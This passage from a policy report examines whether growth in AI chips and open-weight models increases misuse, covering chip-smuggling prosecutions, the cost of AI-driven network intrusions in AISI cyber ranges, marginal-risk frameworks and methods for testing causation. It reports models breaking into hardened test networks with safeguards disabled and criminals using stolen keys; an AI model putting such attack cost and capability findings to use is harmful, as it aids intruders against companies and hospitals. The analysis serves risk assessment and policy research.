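The best-documented diversion of chips is from the United States to China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice-president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, as reported in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth ended up in China. The men are accused of using forged documents and setting out dummy equipment for inspectors to count.

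Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, reports two more cases, the conviction of a Super Micro contractor and a separate indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds similar methods in five prosecutions, including relabelled goods, stops in Southeast Asia and the use of companies that looked legitimate. The US Commerce Department has responded by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some US-headquartered companies.

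These sums are large for a criminal case but would buy only a small share of the world's chips. Assuming a server costs roughly $30,000 per H100-equivalent, $510 million buys 17,000 units. That is less than 0.1% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, and about 2% of the roughly one million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies. Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who get caught. The gap of 1.8 million units between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates for China can't be used to measure smuggling either, because it includes chips rented abroad. The true number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, or conceivably more.

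The chips mostly go to companies and laboratories. Fraudsters who use stolen logins don't need smuggled servers. In a case from late 2025, prosecutors accused four people of sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China for use by Chinese companies. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, adds that smuggled chips reportedly helped develop DeepSeek's model. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

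Smuggled chips might still contribute to misuse indirectly. If a Chinese laboratory uses them to train a better open model and publishes it, unlicensed actors anywhere, such as a hacker in Britain, can download it. How much difference the smuggled chips make depends on what the laboratory could have trained with only its legally obtained chips.

A larger stock of chips doesn't always mean more smuggling. On the day in December 2025 when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a smuggling operation (*Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, The Wire China, 2026). Legal sales add to China's stock but give buyers less reason to pay a smuggler for the same chip. The incentive to smuggle comes from the gap between what Chinese companies want and what they may legally buy. More chips in neighbouring countries would make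 smuggling easier without creating that incentive.

### Whether most misuse is unlicensed

The argument about stocks assumes that a good deal of harm comes from people outside the system of permission. The best-known evidence against this is RUSI's observation in September 2026 that most documented criminal use had involved closed models. But a closed model is not the same thing as licensed access, as this table shows:

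| | With the provider's permission | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed model** | A scammer with an ordinary account | A hacker with a stolen key |
| **Open model** | A customer of a company that hosts the model | A person who runs a downloaded copy |

RUSI's observation is about whether criminals used open or closed models (the rows), while the assumption is about whether their access was licensed (the columns). If half of the criminals who used closed models had bought stolen logins, RUSI could be right and most documented misuse could still be unlicensed. The market for stolen accounts suggests that the number of cases of unlicensed use of closed models (the top right-hand cell) is not small. Anthropic, for instance, found that members of one criminal group had used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But we can't tell from RUSI's judgement or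 the sales figures how the cases divide between licensed and unlicensed access.

Some cases don't fit in any cell. In one incident RUSI cites, criminals planned to attack a popular administration tool with an exploit that Google believes they developed with AI. Google based this on the style of the code, which included textbook formatting and an invented severity score. It doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini, but it couldn't tell which model they did use.

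Documented cases also underrepresent misuse of open models, because providers can monitor their own services but not private copies. A company that rents out the hardware may know only that a customer is using it. Suppose investigators learn of 20% of the misuse of closed models but only 1% of the misuse of private copies of open ones. If they know of 80 cases involving closed models and 20 involving open models, the true numbers are 400 and 2,000. Open models would then account for one fifth of the known cases but five sixths of all cases.

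Those percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown. It would be just as wrong to assume that there must be a vast amount of misuse because nobody could see it. Published cases aren't a random sample of the visible misuse either. Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel it has found, so we can't infer from them what typical misuse looks like.

The most useful evidence comes from investigators who don't depend on an AI company's records. A victim's security team may discover private use of an open model by finding the model on its own servers. Attackers also make mistakes. Lawfare describes a case in which researchers received a copy of a hacker's working files from a machine he was using for attacks. He had hacked at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both models are closed, but the discovery didn't depend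 on what either provider could see of its own service. One case isn't conclusive, but a large collection of such files would be much better evidence than any company's list of banned accounts. The National Cyber Security Centre's autumn findings mention both cheap open models and illegally resold access, which at least suggests that neither channel is negligible.

### Whether a downloader is unlicensed at all

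Someone who downloads a model under a permissive copyright licence has broken no rule. By publishing the file, the developer has arguably licensed everyone to use it. It seems odd to put a student who uses the model for homework in the same category as a thief with a stolen key.

Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 98 uncensored open models behind the 52 websites had licences that barred commercial use, and that 25 of the websites were breaking those licences. Because these terms are about who may make money from a model, whether a website obeys them doesn't show whether it helps people write malicious code.

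The definition of "unlicensed" can decide the argument before anyone looks at the evidence. If downloaders count as licensed, so does a hacker who runs GLM privately, and the share of harm attributed to unlicensed actors falls. If they count as unlicensed, that share rises, but Mistral-7B's 20 million downloads would then look like an enormous population of unlicensed actors, even though hardly any of them may have harmed anybody.

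The case for limiting the stock depends in practice on whether somebody can refuse access to a particular person. A provider can close a scammer's account, and a company that hosts Kimi K3 can turn away a customer. Zhipu can't cut off someone who has already saved a copy of GLM-5.3, and could have kept the model from that person only by withholding the weights from everyone. This report therefore counts downloaders as unlicensed actors, whatever their copyright licence allows, but the number of downloaders shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many people are likely to commit crimes.

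## The argument from stock to misuse, premise by premise

If nobody can cut off a particular misuser, a government might try to limit what there is to misuse. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Unlicensed actors get their supply from the total, because they can't make advanced chips or train leading models themselves.
2. When the total grows, more of it reaches them.
3. The input is a binding constraint, meaning that a shortage of it is what limits misuse.
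4. Misusers who lose one source can't easily switch to another.
5. Defences don't improve as fast as the supply grows.

If all five are true, a smaller stock means less misuse. Someone who accepts four of them can still reject the conclusion.

### A simple model

The argument can be written as a formula:

misuse = k × min(λS, D)

S is the stock, λ is the share of it that misusers obtain, D is the amount they want, and k is the harm they do with each unit. The formula uses the smaller of λS and D because misusers can't use more than they get and won't use more than they want.

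As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000,000 chips and λ is 0.1%, so misusers get 1,000. If they want only 500, they already have enough, and doubling the stock does not increase misuse. If they want 5,000, doubling the stock gives them 2,000 chips and doubles misuse.

The two cases meet where S equals D/λ. If misusers want 500 chips, that threshold is a stock of 500,000, so a government would have to remove half of the million chips before misuse began to fall. If they want 5,000, the threshold is 5 million, and removing any chip from a stock of a million reduces misuse a little. An official who knows S exactly but has no estimate of D can't tell which case applies.

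Doubling the stock can also have less effect for other reasons. In this table, k starts at 1 and misusers want 5,000 chips unless the row says otherwise:

| What else is true | Misuse before the stock doubles | Misuse after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The diverted share falls to 0.05% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misusers want only 500 chips | 500 | 500 |
| Misusers also get the equivalent of 3,000 chips elsewhere | 4,000 | 5,000 |
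| Better defences halve the harm per chip | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### How much of a growing stock leaks

The chips available to unlicensed actors almost certainly come from the total stock. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a small number of companies control several key steps in making AI chips. Smugglers can't build their own chip factories, so every chip they smuggle was originally made by a legitimate manufacturer.

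One objection is that many unlicensed actors, such as the fraudster with the stolen login, never obtain any chips. If we count her use as diverting the provider's computing time, then λ depends on how well people protect their passwords.

Diversion also plausibly grows with the total, because more chips mean more owners, resellers and warehouses, while the number of export inspectors may stay the same. The main objection is that new chips may go to owners who guard them well. According to Epoch AI's data, the five largest owners' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

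Everyone else's compute can grow even while their share of the total falls. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so even if their share had fallen by the full eight points that year, from 37% to 29%, their compute would have grown to about 2.4 times its earlier amount (3 × 29/37). Diversion therefore probably grows with the stock, but more slowly. Legal sales can also reduce smuggling, as the H200 case suggests, so in some places diversion may fall as the stock grows.

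### What an attack costs

*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in early 2026 every type of AI chip had sold out for on-demand rental, and that customers who had machines kept them even after prices rose. This is good evidence that compute could limit a hacker who wants to run his own copy of a model.

But he may need very little of it. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run in its simulated attacks on company networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

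These are costs per run, not per successful attack, and V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others. AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. Actual costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other companies.

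An attacker also pays for failed runs, so if each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, in one of ten attempts. Assuming a Kimi K3 run costs $46, the same as a GLM-5.2 run, a success would cost about $460. One success is too few to give a reliable rate, but many criminal groups could afford even five times that price.

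For harder targets, the choice of model matters more than the budget. AISI's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, has no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 and with 73 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, for $429, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

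AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Both Astra models are also closed, so an unlicensed actor would need a stolen or false account and a way around the safeguards. Still, someone who managed this would need a few hundred dollars' worth of computing rather than a data centre.

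*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how compute could become a tighter constraint. Developers can improve a model's results by training it with more compute or by letting it use more compute on each task (inference). Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude).

By this rule, someone whose model had a tenth of the training compute would need about 27 times as much inference to catch up (10<sup>1/0.7</sup>). A $46 attack would then cost about $1,200. A hundredfold gap would require about 720 times as much inference, or $33,000 per attempt. Whoever downloads or steals the weights has to pay this on every task, so the weights alone would be worth less. However, Ord notes that many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a point, so an attacker with a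 weak model might spend the $33,000 and still fail.

### Harms that could still need a lot of compute

Large campaigns are one case in which access to compute might limit misuse. At $168 each, attacks on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, so completing all 10,000 in a month would require more than 200 simultaneous runs. A group with this plan could easily run short of chips or stolen accounts, although it could start with 50 networks and use the proceeds to pay for the rest.

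Limits on chips make more sense as a way to limit who can train new models. Someone who wants an ability that no available model has must either steal the weights of a better model or train one, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks export controls are useless for stopping people from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

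However, a dangerous ability doesn't always require a large training run. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period. Related tools could help design biological weapons. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adds that information may not be the highest barrier to such weapons, since somebody must still produce the pathogen, which takes the right expertise and laboratory equipment. A lack of expertise or equipment may therefore limit that person more than a lack of chips or weights.

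Whether compute limits misuse therefore depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that before testing a model, developers describe the attackers they have in mind, covering their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone fraudster might lack skill, a ransomware gang might lack a good enough model, and a government might lack only chips. Each would have a different D in the formula, and a cut in the stock of compute might affect only the government.

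### Why the same chips do more each year

The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Costs fall for two reasons. Better hardware performs more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. If i is the money a developer spends, f<sub>h</sub> converts it into operations and f<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance, so that

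performance = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)).

Both functions improve with time. Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", by which people need less money to reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", by which the same money buys a better model. If a model can do something dangerous once it passes a certain level, the biggest spenders reach that level first. Later a medium-sized company can afford to reach it, and eventually an individual can. By then, the biggest spenders usually have models well past that level because of the performance effect.

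Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. If that continued, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $100,000 after five years. A government could not hold misuse constant by freezing the number of chips, because k, the harm someone can do with each chip, would keep rising.

This leads to Toner's distinction between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models are at the time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Limits on large amounts of compute can work for the frontier because the best models keep needing more of it, but these limits get weaker every year for a fixed capability. Toner compares the second case to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because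 ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Pilz and colleagues are a little more optimistic. They think that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks for a time, as long as those risks come from the most capable models. They also point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else gets the model without paying to train it.

### One release can supply everyone

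The formula for chips doesn't work for weights, because weights are non-rival. If a developer publishes one model and λ is 0.1%, the formula implies that misusers get a thousandth of a model, but everyone who can run the model gets all of it.

A better version for weights would be

misuse = N × h(B),

where N is the number of would-be misusers with enough hardware, B is the capability of the best public model they can run, and h is the harm each of them does with a model that good. The number of copies isn't in the formula at all. Suppose 200 criminal groups want to break into the networks of small companies, and suppose that this takes a capability of 60 on some scale. (These numbers are invented too.) If the best public model scores 55, another thousand models that score 55 give the groups nothing. One that scores 61 gives all 200 the ability in the same week.

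Tests of Kimi K3 show that a single release can raise the hacking capability of open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 solved the whole network once. Before that, only four publicly released models had done so, all of them closed.

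A stronger model doesn't improve on every skill. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. An attacker who needed that ability would have gained little from Kimi K3's release.

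Chips still matter because they affect N. Cheaper hardware would let more people run a model as large as Kimi K3, although many of them can already rent the hardware.

### When misusers have another source

The premise that misusers can't easily switch is quite plausible for large clusters, because hardly anyone besides Nvidia and a few other companies sells the necessary chips. But someone who needs only a few hours of a good model can get around a closed account by inventing a new identity, buying a stolen key or downloading an open model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. In their view, chip controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading when open models are at most months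 behind the leading models.

Defenders of limits can reply that some people will give up rather than switch to a source that may be slower, worse or riskier. Displacement weakens the effect of the stock but does not necessarily cancel it. In the table's fourth row, misusers who get 3,000 units elsewhere still do 25% more harm when the stock doubles. Displacement can also increase harm, as when some people who misused prescription opioids turned to heroin.

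Researchers handle this problem with the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm an input adds beyond what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm would happen without open models.
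3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, found six incomplete, and also analyzed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools and nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models for this. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable, because open models could produce images of a specific person, needed little skill, and ran on a phone or laptop.

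Their February 2024 judgement about security flaws is no longer safe to rely on, given what GLM-5.3 can do. The six steps are still useful because they explain how one release can matter a great deal for one harm and hardly at all for another, even though it adds one model to the stock in either case.

NTIA uses a stricter test, under which a risk from a future open model counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies and from weights that are already public. Under the last comparison, the existing stock lowers the marginal risk of each new release, because a model no better than its predecessors adds little risk.

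Assessing the marginal risk of one release at a time can mislead if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose developers publish ten models in a row, each slightly more dangerous than the one before. Each may seem to add little risk, while the ten together add a lot. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Assessing a policy for the next two years should probably involve comparing all the models that developers would publish with and without it. NTIA also warns that the existence of unsafe open models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

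### How much time defenders have

More chips and better models also help network defenders, who have far more of both than criminals do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. In the formula, adaptation lowers k without changing λS. If k falls as fast as λS grows, misuse stays the same.

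Toner calls the time gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it, for example by training the staff of power and water companies, building better defensive software with the newest closed models, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of models with new abilities and by forecasting those abilities earlier. So her argument against permanent restrictions is compatible with temporary ones.

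For hacking, defenders have only a short time to prepare, which AISI equates with its estimated lag of four to seven months. AISI also thinks abilities like those of the Astra models may appear in open models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to fix security flaws within hours and to review any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier. A hospital with old equipment and two IT staff may be unable to do this, even if a large software company can.

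Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders have historically had the advantage. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does, came to use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

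There is a little evidence that defences are holding. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But the second survey came just as the British centre began to see a rise in attacks, and a poll of individuals can miss attacks on companies.

The balance may be worse in other fields. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable biological model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. According to Toner, adaptation could also fail if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if several new threats arrived within a few years. These possibilities are a good reason to slow the spread of the most dangerous abilities, but they support limits on particular releases more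 than limits on the total number of chips.

### From more chips to better open models

The total stock of compute could still matter to someone who needs only a little. A larger stock might lower prices, and it might let developers train stronger models that somebody later publishes.

Rental prices have risen even as the stock has grown. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The total stock was growing quickly, but demand grew faster. This doesn't refute the causal claim, since prices would presumably have risen more without the new chips. But the sums are small for anyone planning a single attack. At those rates, eight H100s for a day would cost about $451 instead of $326, and the extra $125 would deter few criminals who had a promising target.

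The effect on training is potentially much larger. More chips allow a developer to train a better closed model. Open developers then catch up within months, partly by learning from that model, and B rises for everyone who can run the open models. An unlicensed actor with one rented machine could therefore benefit from a data centre he has no access to.

For now, the world's total compute is only loosely connected to the best models. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole because they started with a modest share. If five laboratories used 38% to 51% of the running stock at the end of 2025, taking over everyone else's compute would have multiplied theirs by only 2 to 2.6. After that, they could expand only as fast as the total. Epoch thinks their growth may be tied much more closely to total chip production within a few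 years, so a limit on the total could slow the frontier more then than it would today.

Even then, the total would be a poor guide to the next open model. American companies own most of the world's chips, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came from China, whose companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch's count. A cut in the total that spared Zhipu's chips might affect its next model only indirectly, because the closed models it could learn from would be less advanced. An increase in the chips available to Zhipu could matter far more than the same increase at Google, because Zhipu publishes its best models.

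The effect would also be slow. If a laboratory needs six months to train and release a closed model on new chips, and an open model matches it four to seven months later, unlicensed actors would benefit 10 to 13 months after the chips arrived. They would benefit only if a developer chose to publish the open model's weights, and the number of chips does not indicate whether one will.

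## Methods for testing whether the stock causes misuse

If extra chips take a year to affect misuse, and do so only when a developer decides to publish a model, their effect will be hard to see in crime figures. A spurious effect is much easier to find, because compute, open models, AI users and reported incidents have all been rising together. Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026) reports that Japanese police handled 123 cases of AI-generated sexual deepfakes of children in six months, up from 60 a year earlier. The world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6 times over about the same period, but many other things related to AI also grew.

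### Two series that grow

Suppose the number of AI chips grows by 160% a year. Reports of AI fraud grow by 50% a year, purely because more victims hear about a police hotline. If both start at 100, then after t years

chips = 100 × 2.6<sup>t</sup> and reports = 100 × 1.5<sup>t</sup>.

Chips grow by 160% every year and fraud reports by 50%, so the logarithm of each rises in a straight line over time, and two rising straight lines always have a correlation of exactly 1. An analyst could calculate that 10% more chips go with 4% more fraud reports, and the formula would fit every year perfectly. But the link disappears if the analyst compares annual growth rates, because neither rate changes, so there are no years in which chips and reports both grow faster than usual.

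Real growth rates vary, as in this version:

| Year | Chips | Growth | Reports | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 240 | 140% | 140 | 40% |
| 2 | 672 | 180% | 196 | 40% |
| 3 | 1,613 | 140% | 314 | 60% |
| 4 | 4,516 | 180% | 502 | 60% |

The logarithms of chips and reports still have a correlation of 0.996, but their growth rates have a correlation of zero. Chips grew by 180% in two years and by 140% in two others, and in each pair of years reports grew by 40% in one and 60% in the other.

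Unrelated series can appear related even if they don't grow steadily. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, which are series that move up or down by a random amount each period. Each series was 50 periods long. A standard statistical test should have found a false relationship in about five of the pairs, but it did so in 76. When they used five unrelated series to explain a sixth, the number of false results rose to 96. When they compared the changes from one period to the next, the test gave a false result only 8 times with one explanatory series and 6 times with five.

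They also give a real example, in which an economist tried to explain British consumption from 1947 to 1962 using the money supply and one kind of spending. The formula fit the levels almost perfectly, with an adjusted R² (the share of the variation that the formula explains) of 0.99. For the yearly changes, the adjusted R² was −0.03, no better than guessing the average every time. Longer series don't solve the problem, because the false relationship between two random walks looks stronger as the series get longer, according to an econometrics text from Reed College.

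Granger and Newbold recommend analysing both levels and changes, and they don't claim that using changes solves every problem. If chips affect misuse only after 10 to 13 months, comparing growth in chips with growth in misuse in the same month would miss the effect. An analyst would have to compare this year's growth in chips with next year's growth in misuse. But nobody knows the true delay, and an analyst who tries enough delays will find one that fits by chance.

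### Testing a forecast

An analyst can test whether the stock helps to forecast misuse without knowing whether one causes the other. At the end of each month, the analyst makes two forecasts of next month's misuse, one from past misuse alone and one that also uses the latest figures for chips or open models. After two or three years, the analyst checks which set of forecasts had the smaller average error. A forecast of no change is also a useful comparison, because Granger and Newbold note that such forecasts often do fairly well for economic series.

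The analyst must use only the figures that were available when the forecast would have been made. Estimates of the chip stock come out months late, and researchers later revise them. A forecast for March 2026 that used a figure published that September would look more accurate than it could have been.

A forecast that passes this test can still fail once a government caps the number of chips. If demand for AI was driving both chips and fraud, the forecast would show fraud levelling off while actual fraud continued as before. To judge the cap, the government would need to know how misuse responds when the stock changes but demand stays the same.

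### Totals and individual people

Comparing countries avoids some of the problems with trends, but it can mislead about how individuals behave. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed this with the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. For individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. But across nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.619, probably because immigrants tended to settle where most other people could read.

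The size of the areas also affects the correlation. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the nine regions. A comparison of countries could therefore show a very strong link between AI use and fraud even if that link was weak among individuals.

Totals don't show how much two groups overlap. If 5% of adults in a country have downloaded an open model and 1% have committed online fraud, anywhere from none to all of the fraudsters could have downloaded one.

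Robinson's warning applies less to questions about totals. A minister can find out whether a country with fewer chips would have less fraud without knowing which fraudsters use them, as long as there is reason to think that the countries being compared would have had similar amounts of fraud with equal numbers of chips.

### What each method compares

Researchers have several ways to look for that reason, and this table shows how each could apply to AI:

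| Method | Treated group | Comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of places over time | Regions that gain many AI chips | Regions that gain few | Attacks launched from each region |
| Event study | The world after the release of a strong open model | The trend before the release | Weekly attacks of a kind the model can carry out |
| Difference-in-differences | People in a country that blocks a model | People in similar countries that don't | Fraud by offenders in each country |
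| Instrumental variables | Regions where a late power connection delays a data centre | Regions where the power arrives on time | Attacks launched from each region |
| Tracing | Cases in which investigators find the new model | Cases with an older model or none | Whether the attack succeeded |
| Estimates of hidden populations | Misusers after a release | Misusers before it | Their total number |

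A randomised trial would be more convincing than any of these methods, but researchers cannot assign data centres or criminal opportunities at random. They can only test whether a model helps volunteers with a safe version of a harmful task.

### Comparing places over time

A researcher with several years of data on many regions could fit

M<sub>pt</sub> = a<sub>p</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> + θS<sub>pt</sub> + e<sub>pt</sub>,

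where M is the misuse in place p in year t and S is the stock there. The term a<sub>p</sub> captures lasting differences between places, such as better policing, and b<sub>t</sub> captures anything that affects every place in the same year. The remaining variation is e, and θ is the effect of the stock. This works only if misuse in the regions that gained chips would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest.

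Antonoudi, Seay and colleagues, in *The impact of the online marketplace on fraud*, studied the spread of Craigslist, a classified ads website, across US metropolitan areas between 1995 and 2006. They compared areas that had the site with areas that didn't have it yet. Fraud arrests fell by 11% to 23% after Craigslist arrived, but that could be because online fraudsters are harder to catch rather than because there was less fraud.

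This method works poorly for AI chips because people can use them from anywhere. If a new data centre in Texas makes renting chips cheaper for hackers in every region, misuse rises everywhere. The formula then attributes the whole increase to b<sub>t</sub>, and the estimate of θ is zero even though the chips caused harm.

Open weights are an even worse fit. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, hackers in Lagos and Leeds could download it on the same day. S was the same everywhere, so no calculation can separate the effect of the release from the effects of everything else that happened worldwide at that time.

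### Event studies of a release

Without an untreated group, a researcher can still compare what happened after a release with what the earlier trend would have led to. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. They used about 464 million malicious internet addresses reported to the website AbuseIPDB and about 281,000 cryptocurrency scams reported to another site, Chainabuse. Each data set covered roughly a year on either side of the release. Their equation was

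Y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × time + β<sub>2</sub> × after + β<sub>3</sub> × time since release + error,

where "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. Suppose scam reports had been rising by 10 a week, jumped by an extra 30 when ChatGPT came out, and then rose by 12 a week. β<sub>1</sub> would be 10, β<sub>2</sub> would be 30 and β<sub>3</sub> would be 2.

The coefficients β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> also include the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which could easily have affected both the number of scams and people's readiness to report them. Luu and Samuel acknowledge that a control series would help to rule out other explanations, but their equation doesn't have one, so they can't use it to show that ChatGPT was responsible.

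*The Link Between Explicit AI-Generated Images and Offline Crime*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a study of Japanese police data found significantly more rapes in periods when people engaged most with AI-generated adult material. The study has a similar problem, because anything else that varied over the same periods, such as holidays or the season, might also have contributed.

ChatGPT was also a closed model, and there seems to be no published event study that links the release of an open-weight model to recorded crime. Such a study would be difficult because strong models now come out close together. GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in mid-July, and the National Cyber Security Centre saw attacks rise from September. Attackers need time to adapt a new model, so the rise could be a delayed effect of either release or both, or it could have another cause.

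### Substitutes for an untreated group

Although everyone can download a new model on the same day, it doesn't help everyone equally. Suppose a new open model is the first to write convincing Hungarian, while earlier models already wrote good German. Hungarian phishing messages would be the treated group and German ones the comparison. If reports of Hungarian phishing rise by 50% over the next six months and reports of German phishing rise by 10%, the release would appear to have increased Hungarian phishing by about 36% (1.5/1.1). That estimate is too high if some gangs switched from German to Hungarian, because the release would then have moved some of the harm from one country to another.

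Researchers could also compare people by the hardware they have access to. A model as large as Kimi K3 is at first useful mainly to people who can pay for a cluster of chips. If someone later publishes a version that runs on a home computer, people with only a home computer become the treated group, and people who could already afford to rent a cluster become the comparison group. The outcome could be a crime that people commit privately on their own machines, such as making sexual images of children. However, this test would require police to record what hardware each offender had.

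Platform bans could also provide a test. If Hugging Face removed 500 uncensored models and left 500 similar ones online, a researcher could compare the number of malicious websites built on each group before and after. Lin and colleagues have shown that researchers can link such websites to particular models. But a site is most likely to remove a model that is getting a lot of attention, and the model's popularity might have faded anyway. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to find models that break their rules, so the 500 removed would probably be the most obvious ones. People who had saved copies could also keep using them, so the study would measure the effect of making a model harder to find.

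Developers could create an untreated group on purpose. Casper and colleagues describe staged releases, in which a developer gives a limited number of people access before publishing the weights. If the developer chose those people at random from a pool of applicants, the other applicants would be a comparison group for a few weeks. Researchers could then learn how often ordinary users try to misuse a model, but probably few serious criminals would apply under their real names.

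### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best natural experiment so far came from a privacy dispute. After Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). It remained available in neighbouring countries, so researchers could use difference-in-differences:

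effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes anything that affected all of the countries, such as a busy week for programmers across Europe.

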